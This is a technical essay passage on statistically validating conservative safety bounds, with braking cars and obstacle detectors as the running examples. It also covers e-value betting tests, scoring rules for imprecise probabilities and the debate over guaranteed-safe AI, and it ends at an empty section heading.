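The team should first rule out a faulty measurement, then check whether the violation matters for the safety claim. A stop at 9 m/s² on fresh tyres does not. Suppose instead that a test produces a stop at 3.5 m/s², which takes 57.1 m. If the team lowers the bottom of the interval to 3.5 m/s², it can no longer prove that immediate braking is safe for an obstacle 50 m away. It could instead improve the brakes, restrict the car to roads where such stops do not happen, or add the road surface to the model and give each surface its own interval. The last two options also assume that the car can tell which road it is on, which needs its own evidence.

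Each of these responses except better brakes produces a new envelope that agrees with all the data so far, including the stop that refuted the old one. That agreement is weak evidence because the team chose the new envelope to achieve it. Some methods make the agreement a requirement. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) chooses a model's parameters to minimise the total size of its reachable sets over time and all test cases, while requiring the sets to contain every measurement. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) does the same for robots whose dynamics change when they touch something. With either method, finding no violations in the data used for fitting therefore gives no information about soundness. Making the sets small also leaves as little room as possible around the most extreme measurements.

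The more freedom the team had in setting the limits, the less such a fit proves. Suppose it tests each combination of tyre, temperature and surface once and uses the measured deceleration as the lower limit for that combination. The envelope fits these tests perfectly. But if the team repeats any of them, there is an even chance that the second stop will be worse than the first, since either stop is equally likely to be the worse one. About half of a fresh set of stops would therefore violate the envelope.

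Test data are fresh only until the team uses them to change the model. If a second set of tests also contains a violation and the team widens the envelope again, it needs a third set to test the new envelope.

### What zero violations show

Suppose the team fixes the envelope and then runs *n* new trials, each drawn independently from the conditions the system will meet in use. If a fraction *p* of all such cases falls outside the envelope, the probability that all *n* trials fall inside is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim that *p* is at most 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the usual level, the team needs enough trials that an envelope with a higher rate would contain every trial less than 5 per cent of the time. Since 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.0485, the team needs 59 trials without a violation.

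This is the simplest case of Wilks's formula. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the same calculation gives 29,956 trials. The number of trials is about three divided by the limit. It doesn't depend on how complicated the system is or how the envelope was built, as long as the envelope was fixed before the trials.

The formula also covers one simple kind of fitting, in which the team sets the lower end of the braking interval at the worst of 59 stops. The team can still say with 95 per cent confidence that at most 5 per cent of stops are worse. If it sets both ends from the data, it needs 93 stops to say with the same confidence that at most 5 per cent fall outside the interval. Each further part fitted to the data weakens the claim that a given number of stops can support, and 59 stops are too few to support a claim like this for the envelope with a separate limit for each combination of conditions.

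A confidence level of 95 per cent means that a bad envelope would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time. The probability that a passing envelope is good also depends on how good the team's envelopes usually are, so it need not be 95 per cent. If a team only ever built envelopes with a violation rate of 2 in 10,000, about one in 400 of them would pass 29,956 trials, and every one that passed would be worse than the limit.

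A good envelope can also fail the test, though this is less likely the further its true failure rate is below the limit. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit of 1 in 10,000, the envelope has only a 22 per cent chance of passing all 29,956 trials. At 1 in 100,000 the chance is 74 per cent, and at 1 in a million it is 97 per cent.

Suppose the car decelerates at less than 4.5 m/s² in one stop in 10,000, and at less than 4 m/s² in one in 100,000. A team that claims a lower end of 4.5 will pass the test one time in twenty. A team that claims 4 will pass about three times in four, on the same road and with the same number of stops, but its guaranteed stopping distance is 50 m instead of 44.4 m. A team that claims only that the deceleration is above zero will always pass, but its envelope includes a car that hardly slows down. The maker of a predictive model can't make the test easier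 this way, because a deliberately pessimistic prediction is less accurate.

The calculation also assumes that the team tests only once. Suppose an envelope has a violation rate of exactly 5 per cent, and the team discards each failed batch of 59 stops as unlucky and tries again. The team has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one batch without a violation within twenty attempts. A report that mentions only the last batch would look the same as one from a team that passed at the first attempt.

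The formula assumes that the stops are independent, which is harder to achieve than it may appear. Suppose the road is icy on 5 per cent of days, and every stop on an icy day is a violation but no other stop is. A team that makes all 59 stops on one randomly chosen day has a 95 per cent chance of seeing no violation. If it makes one stop on each of 59 randomly chosen days, the chance is under 5 per cent. In the first case, more stops that day would add no evidence. The same problem arises when all the stops use one car, one set of tyres or one driver, to the extent that violations depend on them.

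The trials also have to represent the conditions of use. A violation rate applies only to the mixture of roads, weather, tyres and speeds tested, so the rate on a dry test track is a poor guide to the rate on a wet street. Engineers can instead deliberately test under bad conditions. If 59 stops on the most slippery surface produce no violation, and that surface is the worst the car will meet, the limit of 5 per cent holds for any mixture of surfaces. Engineers have to use knowledge of tyres and roads to establish that it is the worst, because the 59 stops provide no evidence about untested surfaces.

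Even a successful test only supports a claim about how often violations occur, whereas a sound envelope is never violated. If 100,000 cars each braked hard once a week and 1 in 10,000 of those stops violated the envelope, there would be ten violations a week. The test also doesn't measure how severe they would be, since a deceleration of 3.99 m/s² and complete brake failure each count as one violation.

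### Testing an interval model of a braking car's detector

Perception is a good example of these difficulties, because nobody can derive from first principles how often a neural network will miss an obstacle. In an interval Markov decision process, the envelope for a detector is a range of detection probabilities. A single missed detection is consistent with any range that includes probabilities below 1, so researchers have to test how often the detector misses.

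In their braking study, Cleaveland and colleagues give each stretch of road a Clopper–Pearson interval, a confidence interval for a proportion that contains the true value at least as often as its stated confidence level. They then widen it to allow for changes within the stretch. Because one wrong interval can invalidate the whole model, they divide the permitted error among the stretches. With 40 stretches and 95 per cent confidence overall, each interval needs 99.875 per cent confidence.

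The proof that the parts combine starts with one time step. If the interval for a stretch is correct, it contains the probability that the detector finds the obstacle at any real distance in that stretch. Whether the detector finds or misses the obstacle, the controller gives a command, and the motion model contains the state to which the real car then moves. The combined model therefore allows the real probabilities of the next states, and induction extends this to all steps. The conclusion holds whenever all the intervals are correct, which they are with at least the chosen overall confidence if the widening is large enough.

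If the motion model and the detector model are each conservative, the combined model can be too, so engineers can check the two separately. This argument is valid only if the detection probability depends solely on what the model records, so an unrecorded condition that affects detection, such as fog, would invalidate it.

The researchers tested the result twice. One test simulated the detector as a coin toss with known probabilities, which let them also vary the widening. When they multiplied the widening by 0.7, the range still contained the observed frequency of safe stops, so the full widening was larger than necessary in that test.

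The second test used YOLO11, a neural network for recognising objects, in the driving simulator CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. To build the model, the researchers drove the car towards the Prius 500 times at a constant 6 m/s, starting about 210 m away, and collected 181,000 data points. They then ran the complete braking system 500 times, starting 50 m away at 20 m/s, as in the running example. The car crashed in 330 of these runs, so the true probability of a crash is between 62 and 70 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

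The model's range for the probability of safety contained the whole corresponding interval, from 30 to 38 per cent, for every length of stretch tested. Without the widening, it did so only for short stretches. The range from an older method, which uses the measured detection frequencies directly, without confidence intervals, never contained the true value. The test could therefore refute a bounding model, as it did with this published method.

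The braking runs played no part in building the model and used a different speed, so the result is more than a repetition of the fit. But all 500 runs used one simulator, with the same obstacle, starting distance and speed. They tested only the overall probability of safety, which a wide range can contain even if its parts are wrong. The researchers call their bounds for the simulated detector "quite conservative" when the stretches are long.

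The intervals are probably also too narrow, because the Clopper–Pearson calculation treats the 181,000 data points as independent. The points come from 500 drives, about 360 from each, and successive images of the same car from nearly the same place resemble each other.

### Testing an interval model in a new environment

Cleaveland and colleagues tested their model in the simulated world where they had built it. Vision systems often fail when their surroundings change, so Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, build and verify an interval model in one environment and then calculate how likely the model is to contain the system in another.

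Their method first uses a verifier to find a lower limit on the probability that the system reaches its goal safely, for any probabilities inside the model's intervals. The researchers then collect data in the new environment and calculate a Bayesian probability that the system's real behaviour there lies inside those intervals. For each state, they start with a uniform distribution over the vision system's possible error probabilities, update it with the new data, and draw random samples from the result. The fraction of samples inside the model's intervals is the confidence for that state. The original safety limit then applies in the new environment with the confidence that the data support.

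The main experiment uses a simulated agent that must move from one corner of a square to a target near the opposite corner without hitting the walls. It knows its own position but sees the target's position with noise. The researchers divided the square into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates of the target's position from each. For the original environment, the verifier gave a probability of success between 0.58 and 1. The researchers then ran 1,000 trajectories in each of 14 environments. Four were identical to the original, and the other ten had a constant offset in the noise.

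- In the four unchanged environments the agent always succeeded, and the confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78.
- In the ten shifted environments the agent succeeded in between 2.5 and 50.5 per cent of the runs, and the confidence was 0.0000 every time.

Any threshold in between separates the two groups perfectly. But the shifts in these ten environments ranged from 2.45 to 3 units, in a square only 12 units wide, and cut the success rate by at least half. Peper and colleagues left out the environments with smaller shifts because they could not say conclusively whether those still belonged to the model. Engineers would most need an answer in those cases, since a drop in the success rate to 5 per cent is obvious without any calculation.

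A median confidence of 0.78 also does not support the statement that the safety limit holds with 78 per cent confidence. The median is taken over all the states, so half of them have a confidence at or below it, while the guarantee requires every state to lie inside the model at once. The method updates each state separately, and if a hundred states each had a confidence of 0.78, the probability that all of them were inside would be about 1 in 60 billion. The lowest confidence of any state would be only an upper limit on that joint probability. Peper and colleagues considered using the lowest but rejected it because states with few data points get very low confidence even when the rest of the model is well covered. That is a fair reason for using the median to detect a changed environment.

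The researchers also checked how many real trajectories stayed inside the model, and all of them did. However, the real system made only about a fifth of the transitions the model allowed, so the model was much broader than the real system's behaviour. They could also trade safety against validity by requiring more confidence in the original intervals. This widens the intervals, which raises the probability that the model contains the new environment but lowers the probability of success that the verifier can guarantee.

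In Peper and colleagues' second experiment, a small car in a valley has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out, and a neural network estimates its position from noisy images. The verifier guaranteed a success probability of 0.9991, but they report this for starting states in which the car is already most of the way up the hill and moving fast towards the goal. They name scalability as the most obvious limitation. The model of this toy problem already had about 23,000 transitions, and because the method needs enough data at every state, the amount of test data needed rises with each variable that the model records.

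## Can observations refute a set of probabilities?

A single stop at 3 m/s² refutes the braking interval from 4 to 8 m/s², because every distribution in the matching credal set gives such a stop zero probability. Few credal sets are that easy to refute. Suppose a model gives a camera's detector at most a 10 per cent chance of missing the obstacle in each frame. Data can make this model very hard to believe but cannot contradict it. Even ten misses in a row are consistent with it, although their probability is at most one in ten billion if the frames are independent.

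### Seventeen misses in a hundred frames

Suppose the detector misses the obstacle in 17 of 100 independent frames. The model allows every miss rate from 0 to 10 per cent, so the team calculates the upper probability of 17 or more misses, which is the highest probability that any allowed rate gives to that result. The probability of 17 or more misses increases with the miss rate, so it is highest at 10 per cent, where it is about 0.02. A team that rejects a model when the upper probability is below 0.05 would reject this one.

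The figure holds even if the miss rate changes from frame to frame, as long as it never exceeds 10 per cent. This matters because a set of probabilities can describe two situations. *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2024) illustrates them with coins. If a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, the set expresses ignorance, and enough flips will narrow it to almost a single number. If each flip can have a different bias, the set describes the process itself, and more data might not narrow it.

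In the second case, even long-run frequencies may never settle. Suppose the miss rate alternates between 2 and 10 per cent, with each stretch of frames twice as long as the last. The overall frequency of misses will keep swinging between about 4.7 and 7.3 per cent however long the team records. It never rises above 10 per cent in the long run, so the team can still test the cap, but there is no single true rate to estimate.

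### Betting against the model

The calculation above is valid only if the team decided in advance to use 100 frames. If the team repeats the calculation after every frame and stops as soon as the figure drops below 0.05, it will eventually reject a model whose real miss rate is exactly 10 per cent.

Testing by betting avoids this problem. A gambler who suspects that the miss rate is 20 per cent bets against the model by staking a ninth of his money on a miss before each frame. He bets at nine to one, which is fair if the rate is at the model's limit of 10 per cent. His money doubles after a miss and falls to 8/9 of what it was after a detection. These factors are the ratios of each outcome's probability under his hypothesis to its probability at the model's limit, 0.2/0.1 and 0.8/0.9. After 17 misses and 83 detections he has 2¹⁷ × (8/9)⁸³ ≈ 7.4 times his original stake.

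If the model is right, he cannot expect to profit. For a miss rate *q*, each bet multiplies his money on average by 2*q* + (8/9)(1 − *q*), which is exactly 1 at 10 per cent and less than 1 at any lower rate. His average wealth therefore never exceeds his original stake, whenever he decides to stop. Suppose he plans to stop once he has 20 times his stake. Because he can never have less than nothing, a chance of more than 5 per cent of getting there would push his average final wealth above his stake, which cannot happen if the model is right. A team can therefore watch his money continuously and reject the model once he has 20 times his stake, with at most a 5 per cent chance of ever rejecting a correct model.

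This freedom makes the same 100 frames weaker evidence. If the model is correct, the chance that he ever reaches 7.4 times his stake is at most 1/7.4, or about 13 per cent, compared with 2 per cent from the fixed test. But the team can keep recording, and if misses continue at the same rate, he will pass 20 times his stake after about 150 frames in total.

The gambler also has to choose his bets well. If the real miss rate is 12 per cent, the model is false, but he still loses money in the long run if he bets on 20 per cent. He can change his bet from frame to frame, provided he fixes it before he sees the result. Suppose the detector misses 16 per cent of frames at night and none by day, and half the frames are taken at night. The overall miss rate of 8 per cent is within the cap, so you could never tell from the total number of misses that the model is wrong every night. If he bets only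 on night frames, his money grows by about 1.2 per cent per frame, and he should reach 20 times his stake after roughly 250 of them.

The odds are fair only if the miss rate is at most 10 per cent *given everything that happened before*. Independent frames with a cap of 10 per cent meet this condition, but it can fail if the model limits only the average over all drives. If fog makes the detector miss every frame on one drive in ten and it misses none on the others, each frame has a 10 per cent chance of a miss, which is consistent with the model, but the gambler doubles his money in every frame of a foggy drive. The fixed test fails too. If the model specifies only that each frame has a 10 per cent chance of a miss, the 100 frames contain ten misses on average, but the chance of 17 or more can be as high as 10/17, or 59 per cent. With independent frames, that chance is 2 per cent.

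### Bets as a form of regulation

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), Singh, Rodemann and colleagues use the same kind of bet to decide which AI providers may enter a market. They start from the theory of credal sets, in which a bet is acceptable if its expected gain is at least zero under every distribution in the set. The gambler who bets against the detector model takes the opposite side of acceptable bets, so his expected gain is at most zero under every distribution the model allows. A large profit is therefore evidence against all of those distributions.

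Their regulator sells licences that pay out according to how a provider's system performs on test data. It offers only licences whose expected payout to a provider that breaks the rules is at most the entry fee. The researchers prove that a set of licences can attract every compliant provider and deter every other one if and only if the distributions that break the rules form a credal set. The set has to be convex because a bet that loses on average under each of two distributions also loses on average under any mixture of them. In one simulation, a regulator tested against three forbidden distributions separately, and a provider got a licence by mixing them equally. For the same reason, if a detector's miss rate may switch at random between 2 and 10 per cent in every frame, bets can test only the whole range between those rates.

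The scheme also reverses the burden of proof, because the provider has to win bets against the hypothesis that it breaks the rules, instead of a gambler having to show that the model is wrong. The detector's maker would bet against the hypothesis that the miss rate is 10 per cent or more. If it bets all its money on a detection in every frame, the money grows by a factor of 10/9 per frame and passes 20 times the initial stake after 29 frames without a miss. A single miss would lose all of it. Wilks's formula also gives 29 trials for a limit of 10 per cent.

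### Counting how bad the violations are

Statisticians call the gambler's money divided by his stake an e-value. In general, an e-value is a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the claim under test is true. Financial researchers use e-values to check a bank's forecasts of its expected shortfall, the average loss on its worst days. According to *On E-Backtesting* (2026), older tests of these forecasts often needed restrictive assumptions or a fixed sample size, or achieved their stated error rate only for very large samples. The paper's method, by Wang, Wang and Ziegel, has none of these drawbacks.

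*E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) presents a related method that uses the sizes of losses to accumulate evidence that a bank has reported too low a figure. Under its stated assumptions, the method limits false rejections no matter when testing stops. The test is one-sided, so a bank that reports too high a figure passes, though it may have to hold more capital.

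Bets that depend on the size of a violation also help with braking, where counting violations ignores their severity. Suppose a model claims that cars overshoot the 50 m mark by at most 0.1 m on average, counting every stop within 50 m as zero. In a formula that Singh, Rodemann and colleagues use, each stop multiplies a gambler's money by 1 + λ(*h* − 0.1), where *h* is the overshoot in metres and λ is the size of his bet. With λ = 1, a stop within 50 m multiplies his money by 0.9, a stop at 51 m by 1.9, and a stop on packed snow, at 66.7 m, by 17.6. One very bad stop can almost refute the model, while it takes several slight overshoots to do so.

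### Mismatch outside a probability box

A probability box is a credal set for a measured quantity. Gray, Forets and colleagues (2024) explain in *Verified propagation of imprecise probabilities in non-linear ODEs* that it consists of two bounding curves and contains every distribution whose cumulative curve lies between them. For stopping distances, the curves set a lower and an upper limit on the share of stops that end within each distance. A single distribution is a box whose two curves coincide, and an interval such as 25 to 50 m is a box with step-shaped curves.

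Ferson, Oberkampf and colleagues proposed measuring how well data fit such a box by drawing the cumulative curve of the measured values and calculating the area between the box and the parts of the curve that lie outside it. Suppose a team measures nine stops of 40 m and one of 52 m. Under the box from 25 to 50 m, every stop should have ended by 50 m, but only 0.9 of the measured stops have ended before 52 m, so the mismatch is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 m. If the last stop had been 66.7 m, the mismatch would be about 1.7 m. A model that predicts 28.6 m for every stop has a mismatch of 12.6 m with the original data, because every difference from the prediction counts.

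The box can also be wrong about how often values occur, even when each value is possible. If it requires at least half of all stops to end within 35 m, the nine stops at 40 m add 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 m of mismatch, although each is allowed individually. The measure doesn't show how much mismatch chance alone would produce, so a team with only ten stops needs to calculate that separately.

### Why the widest set always passes

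Widening a probability box can only reduce the mismatch. Similarly, raising the cap on the miss rate can only raise the upper probability of 17 misses, and at a cap of 100 per cent that probability is 1. The gambler can't win against a model with that cap either, because the fair price of a bet on a miss is then the full amount it would pay. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes a bookmaker who fears that the gambler already knows the outcome. The bookmaker can avoid any loss by offering to buy a bet on the event for 0 and to sell it for 1, but these prices imply only that the probability is between 0 and 1.

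For ordinary forecasts, scoring rules prevent this kind of evasion. A scoring rule penalises a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome. Under the Brier score, the penalty for giving an event a probability of *x* is (1 − *x*)² if it happens and *x*² if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is 10 per cent expects a penalty of 0.09 for saying so and 0.10 for saying 20 per cent. The rule is called strictly proper because any answer other than the honest one has a higher expected penalty.

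Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, asked whether a similar rule could reward an honest interval. They first let the forecaster use whichever end of the interval is more favourable, so an interval from *p* to *q* has a penalty of (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't. The interval from 0 to 1 then always has a penalty of zero. The obvious remedy is to add a penalty for width. The table gives the total penalty for three forecasts, each of which has the same total whether or not the event happens.

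| Forecast | No charge for width | Charge of 1 × width | Charge of ¼ × width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 25% to 75% | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| 0% to 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

The middle column is their own example. Someone who honestly believes the probability is between 25 and 75 per cent does better by claiming it is exactly 50 per cent. With a charge of one quarter, 25 to 75 per cent has the lowest penalty of all intervals centred on 50 per cent. A forecaster whose honest interval is 0 to 100 per cent will therefore report 25 to 75, and so will one whose honest interval is 40 to 60. The charge determines the reported width, whatever the forecaster's evidence.

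They proved, in work whose journal version appeared in 2012, that no other formula solves the problem as long as the score is a single number that changes continuously with the forecast. Suppose the score is strictly proper for exact probabilities, meaning that a forecaster who believes an exact probability minimizes the expected penalty only by reporting it. Any interval forecast has two penalties, one for each outcome. If some exact probability does at least as well as the interval under both outcomes, a forecaster who believes the interval has no reason to report it. If none does, then because the penalties change continuously, the interval must either beat some exact probability under both outcomes or have a smaller penalty than a forecast of certainty when the certain outcome occurs. In either case, someone who holds that exact belief should report the interval instead.

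The philosopher Jim Joyce holds that beliefs are rational because of their closeness to the truth, and that sets of probabilities represent beliefs better than single probabilities do. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that these two views are incompatible.

Rewarding exact answers when the evidence is vague can be dangerous. Gray and colleagues report a paradox that Balch and others found: the calculated risk that two satellites will collide can fall when the measurements of their positions get worse. Poor measurements spread an exact probability distribution over a larger region, which leaves less probability in the small region where a collision would happen. An operator could then make a satellite look safer by collecting less data.

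### Ways around the impossibility

Seidenfeld and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the single score with two, one for each end of the interval, and using the second only to break ties in the first. A cautious forecaster, who judges every report by its worst expected penalty, then does best by reporting both ends honestly. Adding the two scores together would remove this incentive, because a completely uncertain forecaster would get a penalty of 2 for the honest interval from 0 to 1 but only 1.5 for claiming exactly 50 per cent.

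Schervish and colleagues keep an ordinary score and count an exact forecast as reasonable if it is the best one under at least one probability in a person's set. The reasonable forecasts are then exactly the probabilities in the set, even when the set has gaps. But the score applies to one forecast at a time, so it doesn't reward anyone for revealing the whole set.

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) attributes the impossibility to indecision. A forecaster with a set of beliefs can't compare two reports when each looks better under some of those beliefs. The user of the forecast can help by announcing a rule for combining the probabilities in the set. This isn't enough, because a forecaster who knows that the user will always take the upper end can report 10 per cent instead of 0 to 10 per cent without penalty. If the user instead announces only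 the odds of each rule, and picks one at random after receiving the report, the forecaster needs to get the whole set right.

A verifier that limits the upper probability of harm uses only the upper end of the probability range, so a score for that end is enough. Seidenfeld and colleagues give such a score for cautious forecasters. But it rewards forecasters for reporting their beliefs honestly, and those beliefs about the detector can still be wrong.

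Fröhlich and Williamson judge forecasts by the decisions they lead to. Suppose stopping for a possible obstacle incurs a loss of 1 unit, driving on incurs a loss of 20 if the obstacle is real, and the real chance of an obstacle varies between 2 and 4 per cent. A car that guards against the worst case in its forecast drives on if the upper end is below 5 per cent. A forecast of 0 to 4 per cent therefore leads to an average loss of at most 0.8 units, while forecasts of 0 to 10 and 0 to 100 per cent make the car stop and lose 1. A wider forecast scores worse only if it changes the decision. However, a forecast of 0 to 1 per cent also makes the car drive on, so it scores as well as 0 to 4 per cent even though it excludes the real chance. Fröhlich and Williamson show that, for sets of probabilities, the forecast with the best score need not be calibrated, meaning that its stated uncertainty need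 not be appropriate.

Machine learning researchers often accept the trade-off between avoiding errors and giving informative answers, and set it by hand. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, rates classifiers by the distance between their predicted set of probabilities and the truth, plus a penalty for the size of the set. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier* (2026) proposes a procedure for learning from users how much caution they want. These methods suit a user who can accept some errors in exchange for more informative answers, but they don't suit a proof that relies on the whole envelope, where such errors are not acceptable.

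### The narrowest valid set

For ordinary forecasts, Gneiting and colleagues proposed choosing the narrowest of those that are valid. By the same rule, a team should compare the widths only of bounding models that have passed its validity checks, so that narrowness never makes up for unsoundness.

Choosing the narrowest valid model can give a bound that is too narrow if every model that has not been refuted counts as valid. Suppose a detector's real miss rate is 8 per cent, and a team sees 8 misses in 100 independent frames. If the team accepts every cap on the miss rate that a test fails to reject at the 5 per cent level, the lowest accepted cap is about 4.1 per cent. That is roughly half the real rate, and of all the accepted caps it came closest to being rejected.

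If the team instead requires the data to support the cap with 95 per cent confidence, as in the reversed bet, the lowest acceptable cap is about 14 per cent. That is nearly twice the real rate, but it is valid. With 80 misses in 1,000 frames, the lowest unrefuted cap would be roughly 6.6 per cent and the lowest supported cap roughly 9.6 per cent. The unrefuted cap would still be too low, so collecting more data doesn't make it safe to treat an unrefuted cap as valid.

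## Is a bound easier to validate than an accurate prediction?

Nobody can predict the temperature in London at noon a year from now to within a degree, but anyone can confidently say that it will be below 50°C. Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI give examples like this when critics say that the world is too complicated to model. The statements in a safety proof have to be true, but they don't have to be exact. The critics answer that a real safety proof would need bounds that are much harder to defend, and that finding them may take nearly as much knowledge as predicting accurately.

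### The exchange over guaranteed-safe AI

In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann argues that the model behind a safety guarantee must be sound, meaning that everything it implies is true, but need not be complete, meaning that every truth follows from it. For example, a model can put a system's temperature below 50 without giving the exact value. Such a guarantee also needs less data about the present. Predicting a variable exactly requires exact starting conditions, but a range of starting conditions may be enough to show that the variable stays below a limit.

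One of the critics she answers is Andrew Dickson, who argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to guarantee that bugs in the code would not make the onboard software fail. The guarantee did not cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software, so even a perfect proof about the software would have left the other 80 per cent.

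Dickson thinks that for the most serious AI threats, both the models and the data to start them from are out of reach. Precisely predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating the virus and a whole body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in one very simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting data are just as hard to get, since a Google project took several years to map about a millionth of one human brain.

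These figures are about exact prediction, but a reader commenting on Dickson's post objects that nobody had proposed that. The proposal was to check narrower questions, such as whether someone is using a DNA synthesis machine to make something harmful.

Ammann describes a check of this kind for guaranteeing that a virus will not infect people. She writes that it is enough to model each pairing of a protein the virus codes for with a protein on the outer membrane of human cells, within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If no viral protein can enable entry into a cell, the virus is not dangerous. The check is conservative and would also reject some useful gene therapies. Each simulation would be far smaller than the one Dickson has in mind. A patch of that radius and 20 nanometres thick contains roughly 60 million atoms, whereas the single cell simulated in 2022 had two billion.

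The check may not be sound. It considers proteins in pairs, but herpesviruses need several of their proteins acting together to enter a cell. It covers only viruses, and Dickson points out that a DNA sequence could also do harm if somebody inserted it into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. It assumes a full list of the proteins on human cells. A modeller could close each gap by widening the check, but the model would then have to get more biology right.

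The other critic is Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool that searches for inputs that make a program misbehave. He likes formal verification but thinks its advocates claim too much for it. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that splitting the problem into a world model, a specification and a verifier has not solved it, because "you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality, and he would rather people spent the time asking directly what harms they fear and why those would or would not happen. He says that proving synthesised DNA is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because about 40 per cent of the RNA in humans is unknown.

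Moving a difficulty can still help if the move makes it smaller. For example, when engineers change a braking controller, they have to restart its road tests, but the range of decelerations that the road and tyres allow stays the same. A commenter on Ammann's post makes the related point that proofs about the other parts of a system confine its possible errors to the gap between the world model and the world, and the gap between the specification and what people want. This doesn't answer Hatfield-Dodds if the gap between model and world was always the hard part.

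He seems to have written the first comment on the post himself, because later commenters call its writer Zac. The commenter describes the claim that sound and non-vacuous over-approximations are feasible as "risible", but would love to see a demonstration project and perhaps lose his bet. Another reader answered that the original paper was less than a year old and that nobody had promised large projects so soon. The first commenter also argues that monitoring a running system, as Ammann recommends, would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That is a good objection to an unconditional guarantee, but Ammann's guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring is meant to detect signs that it is not.

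### How many trials each claim takes

Suppose a predictive model sorts the outcomes of a drive into *k* categories and gives each a probability. Its error ε is the largest amount by which it misstates the probability of any set of categories. If a team estimates the probabilities from *n* recorded drives, the estimate for a category with true probability *p* is typically off by about √(*p*/*n*). Over all categories, these errors add up to at most about √(*k*/*n*). Since ε is half their sum, the team needs up to about *k*/(4ε²) drives. With 1,000 categories and an error of 1 per cent, that is 2.5 million drives.

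To validate a ceiling on the probability of one event, the team needs a run of trials without that event, numbering about three divided by the ceiling. For a ceiling of 1 per cent, 299 drives are enough, however many categories there are. The same trials can cover many harms. If all 299 drives pass without harm of any kind, the ceiling applies to all harms together and so to each of them.

This comparison flatters the bound, since a full distribution answers every question about the outcome while a ceiling answers only one. It is fairer to compare both kinds of claim about the same event. Suppose a detector fails completely on one drive in 10,000. To estimate that rate to within 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, the team has to see about 384 failures, which takes about 3.8 million drives. A ceiling of 1 in 10,000 takes only about 30,000 clean drives, fewer than a hundredth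 as many. But this detector has only a 5 per cent chance of getting through them, because its real rate is exactly at the ceiling. To have a reasonable chance of passing, the team has to claim less or test more:

| Claim about a detector that really fails on 1 drive in 10,000 | Drives needed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 failures in 10,000 | 3,000, with no failure | 74% |
| At most 2 in 10,000 | 53,000, with at most 5 failures | 57% |
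| At most 1.1 in 10,000 | 3 million, with at most about 300 failures | about 50% |
| Between 0.9 and 1.1 in 10,000 | 3.8 million | not a pass-or-fail test |

Validating a ceiling ten times higher than the real rate takes less than a thousandth as many trials as the estimate, but validating one 10 per cent above the real rate takes nearly as many. The saving comes from the gap between the ceiling and the real rate, so a team that needs a tight bound should expect to save few trials.

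For some quantities, a prediction takes less data to validate than a bound. If a car's decelerations have a standard deviation of 1 m/s², about 400 stops are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 m/s². Showing that at most one stop in 10,000 falls below a given deceleration takes about 30,000 stops, 75 times as many. The average is a good prediction of a typical stop, but it isn't enough to judge safety, which depends on the rare bad stops.

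Ammann mentions a robot that Google DeepMind trained to play table tennis entirely in a simulation that its engineers had fitted to data. The hardest part to model was the contact between the soft rubber and the ball, which they approximated with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but Ammann notes that it has no certified limit on its error, so the engineers had a useful prediction without a bound.

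### Ceilings that testing cannot reach

Some harms are so serious that people want ceilings far below 1 in 10,000. Suppose a failure could kill hundreds of people, and the ceiling is one failure in a billion hours. The team then needs about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take one machine about 342,000 years, or ten thousand machines 34 years of running day and night, with no changes to the design. Butler and Finelli used this kind of calculation in 1993 to argue that testing cannot establish such reliability for life-critical software. Estimating the failure rate to within 10 per cent would take about 384 billion hours, so validating the bound takes less than a hundredth of the testing time, but that is still too long to be practical.

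Engineers usually reach such figures by combining parts. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of two redundant components that each fail at most once in *n* uses. If their failures are independent, they fail together at most once in *n*² uses. Two obstacle detectors that each fail in at most one hour in 32,000 would therefore fail together in at most about one hour in a billion. About 95,000 hours without a failure would support the limit for each detector, and a fleet of test cars could drive that many.

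The calculation fails if something can disable both detectors at once. If a snowstorm blinds them together in one hour in a million, the joint rate is at least a thousand times higher than the ceiling. To show by testing alone that shared causes disable both detectors no more than once in a billion hours, the team would again need 3 billion hours without a joint failure. Instead, it can choose sensors that work in different ways, such as a camera and a radar, and explain why the conditions that blind one leave the other working. The bound then depends on whether that argument from physics is correct.

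### Bounds that no amount of data supports

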